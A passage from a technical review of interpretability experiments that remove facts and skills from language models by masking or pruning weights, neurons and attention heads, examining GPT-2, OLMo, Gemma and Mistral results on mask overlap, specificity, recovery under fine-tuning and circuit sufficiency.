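| | Removed share | Target facts | Control facts | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, neuron mask | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| WordNet, random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| ConceptNet, neuron mask | 5.1% | +22,422.0 | +71.9 | +5.4 |
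| ConceptNet, random neurons | 5.1% | +110.7 | +70.4 | +11.2 |

For WordNet, neuron masks have a modest advantage over weight masks in suppressing the target. They did more damage for five of the seven sets, and less for location and magnitude. For ConceptNet the difference is much larger, with the right words becoming roughly 50 times less likely.

The neuron masks raised perplexity on the WordNet control facts by 30%, nearly three times as much as deleting random neurons did. On the ConceptNet control facts, they did about as much harm as random deletion. In both cases they harmed WikiText-2 only about half as much as random deletion, so the training losses did protect general text, but not the model's ability to complete other short factual sentences.

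Bayazit and colleagues attribute this to superposition. The weight masks contain no complete rows or columns of a matrix, so they never switch off a neuron entirely, which fits that explanation. But a search over 42 million weights that penalizes larger masks would be unlikely to delete all of a neuron's connections, whether or not the neuron had several uses.

This explanation is a hypothesis, since Bayazit and colleagues didn't test whether the deleted neurons respond to unrelated facts. They also didn't compare the two kinds of mask with the same share of weights removed, and the neuron masks removed three to six times as many weights. For the building, change and location sets and all three ConceptNet sets, every neuron-mask run exceeded even the loosest limits for choosing a checkpoint, so the results reported for those sets probably come from the last checkpoint of a failed run.

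The loss weights also seem to matter. In the small trial that varied them, with two fact sets and one seed, giving the WikiText-2 loss three times the weight of the others produced neuron masks that raised target perplexity by 298 and control perplexity by only 3.9. Perplexity on general text still rose by 2.9. This is too little data to overturn the main comparison, but it suggests that some of the harm came from the search settings.

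### Other wordings of the same facts

A mask might suppress a particular sentence without affecting the fact it expresses. To check for this, Bayazit and colleagues tested the masked models on 20 other wordings not used in training. These varied the words for the relation and the form of the two nouns but stayed grammatical. The table shows the changes in perplexity for three WordNet sets in GPT-2 small.

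| Fact set | Weight mask, target | Weight mask, control | Neuron mask, target | Neuron mask, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | +492.4 | +3.0 | +866.8 | −325.0 |
| Location | +684.9 | −33.0 | +941.6 | +284.5 |
| Representation | +916.4 | −6.9 | +1,928.9 | +654.5 |

They conclude that the suppression carries over to other wordings, and the perplexity increases for communication and representation are several times larger than with the trained wordings. But perplexity on other wordings was already very high before removal, averaging 3,231 for target facts. Relative to that average, the increases for the weight masks are about 15%, 21% and 28%. With the trained wordings, perplexity on the same sets doubled, except for location, where it quintupled.

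This comparison is rough because the 3,231 is an average over all the target facts, and a few very bad wordings can dominate it. Still, the removal appears to have affected other wordings much less than the ones it was trained on. The test also had little room to show a loss, since a perplexity of 3,231 corresponds to a probability of 0.03%, only about 16 times that of a uniform guess. A fairer test would use several wordings that the model handles well.

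All 20 wordings are also statements with the last word missing, so the test can't show whether the facts survive in other formats, such as multiple choice. The masks of Elhelo and colleagues preserved performance in other formats, but they were trained to do that, so the GPT-2 masks may behave differently.

### Questions from CommonsenseQA

The second check uses a different task, CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions built from ConceptNet, each with five possible answers. Bayazit and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 small could still learn to answer the questions after losing the facts behind them.

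They began with a test set of 1,221 questions. Only 572 had a single-token correct answer, and for 363 of those they could find the ConceptNet relation that links the question to its answer. The facts behind these 363 questions became the target set, which is about ten times the size of the sets on fruit and swimming. The remaining ConceptNet facts served as the control. After training a mask and deleting the selected weights, they fine-tuned the damaged model on the benchmark's training questions in one of three ways:

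- Head tuning freezes GPT-2 and trains only a new classifier, which reads the model's final output and picks an answer.
- LoRA also freezes GPT-2's weights but adds small trainable matrices to every block.
- Full fine-tuning trains all the weights, including the deleted ones, which start at zero and can grow back.

The table shows percent accuracy on the 363 target questions, averaged over three seeds. The last three columns show changes in percentage points relative to the intact model after the same fine-tuning.

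| Fine-tuning | Intact model | Random weights | Neuron mask | Weight mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head tuning | 37.19 | −3.21 | −6.61 | −14.42 |
| LoRA | 48.67 | −1.75 | +1.28 | −3.95 |
| Full | 42.79 | +2.39 | +1.47 | −3.60 |

With head tuning, the weight mask reduced accuracy to 22.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The model answered about 52 fewer questions correctly, compared with 12 fewer after random deletion. This is the clearest evidence in the study that removal affects more than the sentences used in training, because the model also fails on questions in a new form.

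The drops are much smaller under LoRA and full fine-tuning, at 14 and 13 questions. Accuracy with the weight mask was 2.2 points lower than with random deletion under LoRA, and 6.0 points lower under full fine-tuning. The LoRA difference is only eight questions out of 363, so it could be due to chance.

The weight mask also lowered accuracy on the rest of the test set, which is another reason for caution. By subtraction, accuracy on those 858 questions fell by about 3.6 points with head tuning, 2.2 with LoRA and 5.8 with full fine-tuning, where the drop was larger than on the target questions. Accuracy on a separate development set of 1,241 questions fell by only 1.5 points with full fine-tuning, so the 5.8-point drop may be partly due to chance. Even so, the 3.6-point drop on the target questions can't by itself show that the loss was specific to them.

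Bayazit and colleagues tested specificity more directly. They split the 363 questions at random into halves that shared no facts, trained a separate mask for each half, and measured the effect of both masks on both halves.

| Fine-tuning | Questions tested | Mask for these questions | Mask for the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head tuning | First half | −15.11 | −7.28 |
| Head tuning | Second half | −9.93 | −6.95 |
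| LoRA | First half | −2.95 | −3.14 |
| LoRA | Second half | −4.39 | −2.02 |
| Full | First half | −5.33 | −0.92 |
| Full | Second half | +0.36 | +4.39 |

On average, accuracy was 3.6 points lower on the half of the questions that a mask targeted than on the other half. The six differences range from almost nothing to 7.8 points, and five are in the expected direction. When Bayazit and colleagues deleted random weights in the same amounts as the two masks, the two results for any one half never differed by more than 1.8 points, which gives a sense of the noise. The split-half check therefore suggests that the masks are somewhat specific to the questions they target, even under full fine-tuning, where the comparison with the rest of the test set was least favorable.

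GPT-2 may recover under fuller fine-tuning because it learns the missing facts again from the training questions. Alternatively, the facts may have survived in some form, with the deletion blocking only the way GPT-2 normally expresses them, and fine-tuning may have created another way. Head tuning can do neither because it leaves the damaged model unchanged. Bayazit and colleagues leave both explanations open for the neuron masks, whose effect disappeared entirely under LoRA and full fine-tuning. They cite *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024), which found that pruned models regained their performance within a few epochs of retraining.

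The LoRA result suggests that recovery doesn't require restoring the deleted weights individually. The added matrices had rank 16, so each can change the computation along only 16 directions, far too few to restore a large, scattered set of individual weights. Yet LoRA brought accuracy about as close to the intact model's as full fine-tuning did.

Some recovery is possible without any training. Elhelo and colleagues ablated the units in Gemma-2-9B behind facts about which country a landmark is in. When the model had to answer directly, accuracy fell by 20% to 72%, depending on the question format. When it could write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell by only 12% to 30%. Much of the missing knowledge was therefore still in the model and available by another path. Whether the same holds for GPT-2 small is unknown.

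### Whether a dozen facts make a domain

Bayazit and colleagues note that all their data are in English and that all their models belong to the GPT-2 family, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters. Later work by Elhelo and colleagues covers two other model families, OLMo-2 and Gemma-2. The restriction to single-token answers also matters, because it ruled out more than half of the CommonsenseQA test questions and excludes most names, dates and explanations.

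The size and makeup of the fact sets most limit what the experiment can show about modular knowledge. The location set consists of 19 statements such as "A region is a location" and "A district is a region", and every WordNet fact has this form. The experiment doesn't test other knowledge of location, such as where Paris is or what "north of" means. The ConceptNet sets come closer to covering a domain. The fruit set has 36 facts with 12 kinds of relation, including what fruit is used for and what contains it, but it is still a short list built around a single word.

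Because the sets are so small, a mask may be suppressing a few answer words in a certain type of sentence. That would fit the results in GPT-2 small, where the two most thoroughly suppressed sets, location and magnitude, have only seven different answers each, fewer than any other set. But the communication set also repeats its answers, with nine for 16 facts, and it was only weakly suppressed. In GPT-2 large and XL, the most strongly suppressed set was representation, where every fact has a different answer, so the pattern in GPT-2 small may be a coincidence.

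A direct test would train a mask on half the facts about location and measure the effect on the other half. If GPT-2 had a part for that domain, it should get worse at predicting those facts too. The CommonsenseQA experiment has this structure, but its halves are random mixtures of topics, so it can show only that a mask affects the list it was trained on more than another list. That result fits separately stored facts as well as it fits modules. On this evidence, GPT-2 loses a list of predictions, and a dozen WordNet triplets are too few and too similar to represent a domain.

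## Why different sets of weights can remove the same facts

Bayazit and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for the weights behind three sets of WordNet facts (communication, location and representation). For each set, they trained three masks on the same facts, changing only the random seed. On average, only 3.7% of the weights that appeared in at least one of the three masks appeared in all three. If GPT-2 kept a body of knowledge in one particular part, separate searches for that knowledge should find the same part each time.

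### How much the masks overlap

The 3.7% overlap (IoU) compares three masks at once, though IoU usually compares two sets. Together, the masks cover 3.1% of the searchable weights, and all three share 0.1%, which fits a three-way ratio of 3.7% after rounding. Three masks can never overlap more than any two of them do, so this figure makes the masks look more different than comparing them in pairs would.

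The same sizes can be used to estimate the overlap between two masks. About 0.5% of the searchable weights appear in at least two masks. If 0.115% appear in all three and 0.385% in exactly two, the three pairwise intersections add up to 0.385 + 3 × 0.115 = 0.73%, or about 0.24% per pair. An average mask removes 1.2% of the weights, so two masks together cover about 2.2%, and the weights they share are roughly 11% of that.

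If each mask picked 1.2% of the weights at random, the share of weights in all three masks would be 0.012³, and the share in at least one would be 1 − 0.988³. The expected overlap is the ratio of these, about 0.005%. For two masks, it is 0.012/(2 − 0.012), or about 0.6%.

| Masks compared | Three at once | Two at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Same facts, different seeds | 3.7% | about 11% |
| Different facts, same seed | 3.6% | – |
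| Expected by chance | 0.005% | 0.6% |

The real masks overlap far more than random ones, but the overlap seems to have little to do with which facts they suppress. Three masks for different fact sets overlap by 3.6%, almost exactly as much as three masks for the same set. The weights they share probably reflect something common to all the searches, such as the control data or the form of the sentences.

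The comparison isn't quite fair because the masks for different facts had the same seed. They may have shared some random draws during training, which could have raised their overlap. Masks that differ in both facts and seed would make a cleaner baseline. Even so, it is hard to identify the facts from individual weights.

The masks are much more consistent in which regions they delete weights from. Deletions are densest in blocks 7 and 12, the first and last blocks searched, especially in their attention layers. There they are concentrated in head 10 of block 7 and heads 1 and 9 of block 12. Within the heads, the value matrices, which extract what a head carries over from other positions, lose a larger share of their weights than the query and key matrices.

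Bayazit and colleagues take this as support for earlier findings that particular heads encode semantic relations. But the pattern is similar for all three fact sets, so it doesn't distinguish knowledge of location from knowledge of communication. Every fact in these sets is that one thing is a kind of another, and the heads may encode that relation regardless of topic. Block 7 is also the earliest block that the search could change, which may partly explain its density.

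This concentration also explains some of the overlap. For instance, if the weights in every mask came from the same tenth of the model, two masks would overlap by about 6% by chance.

Masks over whole neurons are much more stable, overlapping by 34% to 44% across three seeds, compared with less than 0.1% by chance. But these are also the masks that damaged unrelated facts. A search can return the same neurons every time because they matter for many facts, so stability across seeds isn't enough to show that a part of the network belongs to one body of knowledge.

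Trained weight masks can overlap heavily. Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for each of 100 combinations of a small image-recognition network and a pair of image classes, and the two masks overlapped by 93% on average. Bayazit and colleagues cite this study for the claim that masks can vary greatly between seeds, but its stability test found the opposite. However, the networks in the study were far smaller than GPT-2, and the masks selected weights to keep rather than delete, which may matter because there are often more ways to break a computation than to preserve it.

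### What happens when masks are combined

Bayazit and colleagues also combined the three masks for each fact set and measured the effect of deleting the resulting weights. The table shows changes in perplexity, averaged over the three fact sets.

| Weights deleted | Removed share | Target facts | Control facts | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mask | 1.2% | +379.1 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Weights in any of the three masks | 3.1% | +1,984.4 | +44.9 | +4.7 |
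| Weights in at least two masks | 0.5% | +4.9 | +4.5 | +1.1 |
| Weights in all three masks | 0.1% | +7.9 | +3.7 | +2.1 |

Deleting the union of the masks raises target perplexity by about five times as much as deleting one mask. Deleting only the weights the masks share has almost no effect on the target facts, which start at an average perplexity of 168. If the facts had a small common core that every search found along with some irrelevant weights, deleting the shared weights would cause most of the rise in perplexity.

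The union is less selective than a single mask. It raises perplexity on the control facts by about 60%, which Bayazit and colleagues say is similar to the effect of deleting the same number of random weights. But it raises perplexity on the target facts nearly thirteenfold.

The paper gives exactly the same figures for combining weight masks across different fact sets, so one of the two tables probably contains a copying error. If the error is in the table for different seeds, the results above and the pairwise estimate of 11% belong to masks for different facts.

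If the table is right, the results count against two simple explanations for the low overlap. The first is that GPT-2 stores complete backup copies of each fact. Removing one copy would then leave the answer intact, but each mask suppresses the facts on its own. The second is that recalling a fact depends on a chain of steps, and different masks break the chain at different points. If one mask broke the chain completely, adding another would have no further effect, though partial breaks could still add up.

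The figures fit better with many small contributions spread over many weights. The union contains 2.6 times as many weights as a single mask and has about 2.2 times the effect on a logarithmic scale. The comparison is rough because it averages raw perplexities over three very different fact sets.

### A network with six weights

Separate masks can arise without separate stores of knowledge. For example, suppose a network has six weights, each of which adds a fixed amount to a target output and a control output.

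| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Contribution to the control | 3 | −3 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Deleting either weights 1 and 2 or weights 3 and 4 cuts the target to 4 and leaves the control at 6. Deleting all four cuts the target to 2 and still leaves the control at 6.

Every weight contributes equally to the target and also contributes to the control. An experimenter would still find two subnetworks with no weights in common, each selective for the target, whose effects add up perfectly. Each subnetwork looks specialized only because its two weights' contributions to the control cancel.

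The example also reproduces some of the odder results from GPT-2. Weights 4 and 6 form a third pair that cancels, and no weight appears in all three pairs. Deleting every weight in any of the three pairs cuts the target to 1 but also lowers the control to 4, much as the union of masks in GPT-2 suppresses more and does some harm.

Weight 4 appears in two of the pairs. Deleting it alone barely lowers the target but raises the control to 8, which deleting either full pair does not do. In GPT-2, deleting only the weights common to all three masks raised perplexity on WikiText-2 by 2.1, while deleting a full mask, which includes those weights, raised it by 0.4. Deleting the rest of the mask must therefore have offset some of the damage.

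In the six-weight network, deleting any two weights lowers the target to 4, so a chosen pair suppresses it no more than a random pair does. But in GPT-2, the trained masks suppressed the WordNet facts 24 times as much as random deletion did, so some weights, or combinations of weights, must matter much more for the target facts than others. Those weights still don't have to be dedicated to the target facts. If the weights' contributions to the target varied and some were negative, a search could pick the weights with the largest positive contributions, while the contributions of randomly chosen weights would largely cancel out.

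GPT-2 is also nonlinear, so the effect of deleting one weight depends on which others remain. The example therefore shows only that selective, disjoint and additive masks would be possible without weights dedicated to particular facts, not that GPT-2 has no such weights.

Low overlap alone doesn't rule out dedicated weights, because GPT-2 could have many more weights for location than a mask needs to delete, and each search could pick a different selection. But masks for the same facts should then overlap clearly more than masks for different facts, and the reported figures are almost equal.

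### The test for spurious subnetworks

Small further random deletions didn't bring the facts back, so Bayazit and colleagues concluded that their masks captured meaningful structure and weren't accidental.

The test makes it unlikely that suppression depends on a delicate balance among the deleted weights, but it can't rule out that many other masks also work. In the six-weight network, deleting weights 1 and 2 would pass because any further deletion lowers the target again, but deleting weights 3 and 4 would pass too.

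The test is also weak at finding compensating weights, because it deletes weights at random. If deleting a few thousand particular weights would restore the facts, a random deletion of 0.5% of the weights would include only a few of them, along with about 200,000 others. A stricter test would train a second mask to find further deletions that restore the facts.

### Subnetworks that can do the job alone

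A subnetwork that could produce the facts without the rest of GPT-2 would be a better candidate for a part that stores them. Bayazit and colleagues trained one mask solely to express the target facts, but they reported only the effect of deleting the subnetwork it selected, so it is unknown how well that subnetwork predicts the facts on its own.

Even a good result would need careful interpretation, because the embeddings and the six lower blocks would still be in place. The selected weights would only have to finish a computation that the rest of the model had begun.

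Training a mask can also create an ability that the full network doesn't use. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which masks over random, untrained weights performed a task reasonably well. To check whether their own masks had created new abilities, they applied them to only about half of a network's layers. If the masked layers had started computing something new, the unmasked layers should have been unable to use the result. Accuracy fell only slightly in all but one case, a very large network on a simple task.

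Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, tested sufficiency directly in GPT-2 medium. They represented the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the feed-forward layers and the output. An edge connects one node's output to a later node's input. They went through the edges one at a time, set each edge's contribution to zero, and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. They removed the edge if the fall was below a threshold, and the edges that remained formed the knowledge circuit.

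They built a circuit for each of 14 kinds of knowledge, using facts that the model already knew, and tested each circuit on other facts of the same kind. The score is the share of facts for which the right answer is among the model's ten most likely tokens. Each circuit keeps less than 10% of the graph. On the facts used to build them, the circuits scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.98 for the full model. On the test facts, the circuits scored 0.47, slightly above the full model's 0.44. Random circuits of the same size scored zero throughout.

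The similar averages on the test facts hide large differences between kinds of knowledge:

| Kind of knowledge | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Language of a country | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Birthplace suggested by a name | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Category of an object | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Gender associated with an occupation | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Color of the inside of a fruit | 0.93 | 0.13 |
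| Average of all 14 kinds | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Of the 14 circuits, five beat the full model, five matched it and four did worse. Yao and colleagues suggest that the better circuits contain the relevant knowledge and that noise from other components worsens the full model's performance. But a circuit that answers far better than the model doesn't faithfully reproduce what the model does. Zeroing the other edges may itself have helped, since it can remove components that work against the right answer.

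The scoring is also lenient. A circuit that listed the ten most common languages for every country would score well on the first row of the table without encoding which languages are spoken where. The experiment doesn't test whether a circuit for languages also answers questions about landmarks, so it can't show that the circuit is selective.

The circuits don't necessarily contain few weights either. Each feed-forward layer is a single node, so a circuit that keeps one edge into the layer and one out of it can use all of the layer's neurons. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025), which follows knowledge circuits through further training, states that a circuit should be able to reproduce the full model's performance on its own. By that standard, the GPT-2 circuits partly succeed for some kinds of knowledge and clearly fail for others.

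### Whether a sufficient subnetwork is unique

A subnetwork that can do a task alone may not be the only one that can. Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs. The masks for the two sums had few weights in common, even though the tasks are identical and a network could reuse the same weights for both. When the researchers deleted the weights in the first sum's mask from a feed-forward network, accuracy fell to 20% on that sum but stayed at 94% on the other.

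The low overlap wasn't due to a flaw in the method, because the masks overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers when the researchers edited a network so that both sums had to use those layers. In a second experiment, the networks learned addition and multiplication with shared inputs and outputs. The masks shared more weights, mainly in the input and output layers, even though the operations were different. In these networks, shared weights reflected shared inputs and outputs more than similar tasks.

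In another variant of the experiment, the researchers left the input and output layers whole and deleted only the hidden-layer weights in the mask for one sum. Accuracy remained around 90% on both sums, including the one whose weights they had deleted. They suggest that the network contains several subnetworks that can each compute the same sum, though they say the cause remains unclear. A mask may therefore identify just one of several sets of weights that are sufficient for a task, and deleting that set may have little effect.

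In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the valid explanations of networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They call an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, when it is the only one that meets the criteria for validity. One of their networks, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. These circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, where an interpretation assigns a logical operation to every neuron in the circuit.

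The problem grew with network size. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They examined only its last few layers, which were three neurons wide, and found 3,209 valid circuits.

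Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the possible explanations to one. They ask why a completely different explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron.

These results don't carry over directly to GPT-2. When a network had to learn several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four operations. GPT-2 has to predict text on every subject with a limited number of weights, so it may likewise have less room for alternatives than a network that learns only XOR, but it is also vastly larger. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but argue that someone would have to show why.

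Any mask that suppresses a list of facts with little other damage to the model is good enough if suppression is the only goal, but identifying which part of GPT-2 stores those facts requires a reason to prefer one mask over the others that also work.

### The same question in newer models

Elhelo and colleagues use their masks over neurons and heads to argue for a stronger conclusion, that a model uses different parts for the same fact in different formats, such as open questions and multiple choice. In one version of the experiment, they forced the masks for different formats to be disjoint. Without that requirement, the masks for a fact still overlapped by only 5% for neurons, compared with 0.4% for random neurons from the same layers.

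There is better evidence that these masks are sufficient than there is for the GPT-2 masks. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, copying the selected units' activations into a run with the country's name blanked out restored 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy, depending on the format. It restored little for other facts or formats. However, the rest of the model was still in place, so the units supplied the missing information but did not have to produce the answer on their own.

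The main argument is that if a model had one store of facts and separate circuitry for reading it in each format, damage to the store should affect a fact in every format, and damage to the circuitry for one format should affect every fact in that format. The ablations produced neither pattern.

The difficulty is that the masks were trained to avoid both kinds of damage. In the six-weight network, the target could be a fact in one format and the control could be the same fact in another. A search would find a pair of weights whose removal affects only the target, even though both outputs use all six weights.

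Elhelo and colleagues address a similar objection, that a large network has so many possible subsets that a search will always find one that works. They reply that they measured the effects on wordings and facts left out of training. This rules out masks that merely fit the training prompts, but it doesn't rule out real cancellation, which would also hold for new wordings.

There is no baseline for repeated searches. If two searches for the same fact in the same format also found subsets that overlapped by only 5%, the low overlap between formats couldn't be attributed to the change in format. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't determine how many subsets can encode a given fact, and they propose repeating the search while excluding the units already found.

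They also have evidence that doesn't depend on masks, from following OLMo-3-7B through training. They looked at cases in which the model could already retrieve a fact in one format and could generally handle another. If both formats drew on a single shared store, the model should have been able to retrieve the fact in the second format too, but in 48% of 1,031 cases it couldn't. This supports the claim that knowledge depends on format, whether or not the masks have found the right neurons.

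### Parts that survive hostile ablations

One response to all these alternatives is to require a part to meet further criteria besides having the right effect when removed. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It tries to divide all of a model's weight matrices into components, rather than searching for one chosen body of knowledge.

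VPD decomposes each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one blocks, plus a remainder that training keeps small. Each block reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. A block can spread over all the weights in a matrix, and a matrix can have more blocks than it has rows or columns. VPD can therefore separate computations that share neurons, as expected under superposition.

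A second network learns to predict, for each token position, how important each block is to the model's output. A value of 0 means the block can be deleted there without changing the output, and a value of 1 means it has to stay. Training pushes these values down so that as few blocks as possible count as important on any input.

The crucial requirement is that the blocks that count as unimportant can be deleted in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. An earlier version of the method checked this with random combinations. VPD searches for the combinations that change the output most and trains the decomposition to preserve the output when those blocks are deleted.

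This test would reveal the pairs in the six-weight network. Someone trying to disturb the control would delete weight 1 and keep weight 2, which lowers the control from 6 to 3, so neither weight could count as unimportant for the control. The GPT-2 masks were not trained to pass such a test, because training preserved the control facts only for the case where the whole mask is deleted. When Bayazit and colleagues restored some of the deleted weights at random, perplexity on the control facts and on WikiText-2 initially rose, which suggests that the masks would fail the test.

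The requirement doesn't guarantee a single way to divide the weights into components. If weights 1 and 2 formed one component, they would always switch off together and the control would be safe. But we could also pair weight 4 with either weight 3 or weight 6, since 3 and 6 make identical contributions. VPD also aims for few important components and for simple ones, and it relies on these goals to choose between such divisions, but they wouldn't help in this example.

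Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. They found components with recognizable roles, including some that spread over several attention heads, and used them to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons. This shows that the method can find usable parts in a real, if small, language model. But the method assumes that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, so the result isn't neutral evidence that such models are modular.

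## Removing a whole skill by pruning neurons or attention heads

Bayazit and colleagues removed lists of 11 to 40 facts. Writing computer code is a far broader skill, since it draws on vocabulary, syntax and some grasp of what a program does. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to delete this skill from several models by selective pruning, which needs no trained mask. They compared each neuron's activity on code and on general text, then deleted the neurons that were relatively most active on code.

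### Scoring neurons by their activity

Selective pruning repeats four steps:

1. Run the model on a sample of target text and a sample of control text, and record every neuron's activations.
2. Calculate each neuron's importance on both samples, and divide its importance on the target by its importance on the control.
3. Delete the neurons with the highest ratios, usually 2% of the original number.
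4. Return to step 1 with the pruned model.

The scores need recalculating because other parts of a model sometimes compensate for deleted ones. In the main experiments, Pochinkov and Schoots continued pruning for 50 steps, until no feed-forward neurons were left.

They tried four definitions of importance. In the formulas, z(d) is the neuron's activation on token d, z̄ is its average activation, and N is the number of tokens.

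- Frequency is the share of tokens for which z(d) > 0.
- Mean absolute activation is (1/N) Σ |z(d)|.
- Root mean square is √((1/N) Σ z(d)²).
- Standard deviation is √((1/N) Σ (z(d) − z̄)²).

Whichever definition of I one chooses, the neuron's score is I(target) / (I(control) + ε), where the small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose three neurons have the following activations on four tokens of code and four tokens of general text. The last four columns give each neuron's scores, ignoring ε.

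| Neuron | Code | Text | Frequency | Mean absolute | Root mean square | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0.4 | 2 | 10 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| B | 4, 2, 4, 2 | 3.5, 2.5, 3.5, 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.04 | 2 |
| C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Neuron A has a mean absolute activation of (0 + 2 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1 on code and 0.4/4 = 0.1 on text, so its score is 10 and it would be pruned first. Scoring by frequency would prune C first, because C is active on every code token, though only weakly, and on just one text token. B is about as active on text as on code, but its activations vary twice as much on code, which only the standard deviation detects. Pochinkov and Schoots found mean absolute activation the most reliable of the four measures and used it for their main results.

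All four definitions measure a neuron's activity, not its effect on the output. A neuron with activations a thousand times smaller than A's would have the same ratio, though deleting it might change nothing. A search can also delete neurons that the whole model depends on. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned Llama-2-7B to reduce toxic text, removing 0.5% of its feed-forward and attention neurons lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After they removed another 0.5%, accuracy fell to 0% and perplexity rose above 100,000. They suspect that the pruning had removed a few neurons with very large activations.

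### Pruning curves

A pruning curve plots accuracy on the control (horizontal axis) against accuracy on the target (vertical axis) after each pruning step, both as shares of their starting values. The curve starts at (1, 1) and ends at (0, 0), when nothing is left to prune. It follows the diagonal if the deletions harm both equally, but drops steeply before moving left if they mainly remove the target.

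In earlier experiments, Pochinkov summarized each curve by the area under it, scaled so that the diagonal has an area of 1. The separability score is 100 × |1 − area|, which runs from 0% for the diagonal to 100% for perfect separation. Because of the absolute value, the formula also works for the reverse experiment, which removes the model's ability on general text and keeps its ability on code, so the curve lies above the diagonal.

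For example, suppose a model keeps 80% of its accuracy on the control when it is down to 20% on the target, and the curve is straight on either side of that point. The area under the curve is 0.08 to the left of the point and 0.12 to the right, or 0.20 in total. The area under the diagonal is 0.5, so the scaled area is 0.20 / 0.5 = 0.4 and the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, or 60%.

Very different curves can have the same score. A model scores 40% if it loses 40% of its accuracy on code before general text suffers at all, then loses the rest of both in proportion. A model also scores 40% if it loses code and text equally until both are down to 63%, then loses its remaining accuracy on code while text holds steady. Anyone who wanted a working model without code would prefer the first.

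The score also covers every stage of pruning until the model is empty, so much of it comes from models too damaged to be useful. It doesn't correct for a random baseline either, so if random deletions harm performance on code sooner than on text, a search no better than chance will still get a positive score. In Pochinkov's early tests, the larger OPT and Galactica models, both from Meta, scored roughly 65% to 75% for code against general text, but at most about 35% for Python against other code.

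### How well code separates from general text

In the largest OPT model in the 2024 experiments, with 6.7 billion parameters, pruning could reduce accuracy on code by about 35% while reducing accuracy on general text by 5%. Reducing code accuracy by 80% reduced general-text accuracy by 20%. When perplexity on code rose 64-fold, perplexity on general text doubled, so the increase on code was six times as large on a logarithmic scale.

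The general text used as a control came from the Pile, a mixed collection that is about 10% code. Pochinkov and Schoots filtered out everything labeled as GitHub, but some code probably remained. Part of the drop in performance on the general text may therefore come from the model getting worse at code.

Separating Python from other programming languages was harder than separating code from general text. Neurons that look specific to Python when compared against general text may therefore be used for every programming language. In an image classifier, however, recognizing birds separated well from recognizing everything else.

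Pochinkov and Schoots also compared feed-forward neurons with attention neurons, their term for the individual numbers in a head's output before the output matrix. Their measure was the largest gap at any point in the pruning between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text.

| Neurons pruned | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
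| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

Feed-forward pruning was twice as selective in OPT but no better in Pythia. One possible reason is dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. The three models trained with dropout separated better than Pythia, which was trained without it. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected the opposite, because they thought dropout would make models redundant and so harder to separate. They suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialized. This remains a guess, because only one family was trained without dropout and the families differ in many other ways.

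Accuracy here is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is right. Many tokens in code are trivial, and the most common ones in Python include spaces, line breaks and brackets. When Pochinkov and Schoots ignored the 50 most common tokens, the pruning looked slightly more selective, so it evidently removed more than punctuation. But they leave open whether it removed knowledge of programming or just the ability to handle text laid out as code. They also didn't test how much retraining would restore the skill.

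Another experiment applied the method to GPT-2 large, with toxic internet comments as the target and civil ones as the control. Deleting 6.5% of the attention neurons cut the share of toxic comments among 1,000 generated ones from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 18.0 to 18.5. This is a bigger behavioral change than any in the fact experiments on GPT-2, though all 1,000 comments continued the same opening sentence.

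### The follow-up on Mistral 7B and an image model

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, applied selective pruning to many kinds of text in Mistral 7B. For each kind, they deleted feed-forward neurons until accuracy had fallen by about 20%, which took 3.4% of the neurons on average. (The paper prints the scoring ratio upside down, which would select the neurons least specific to the target, but the results fit the original version.)

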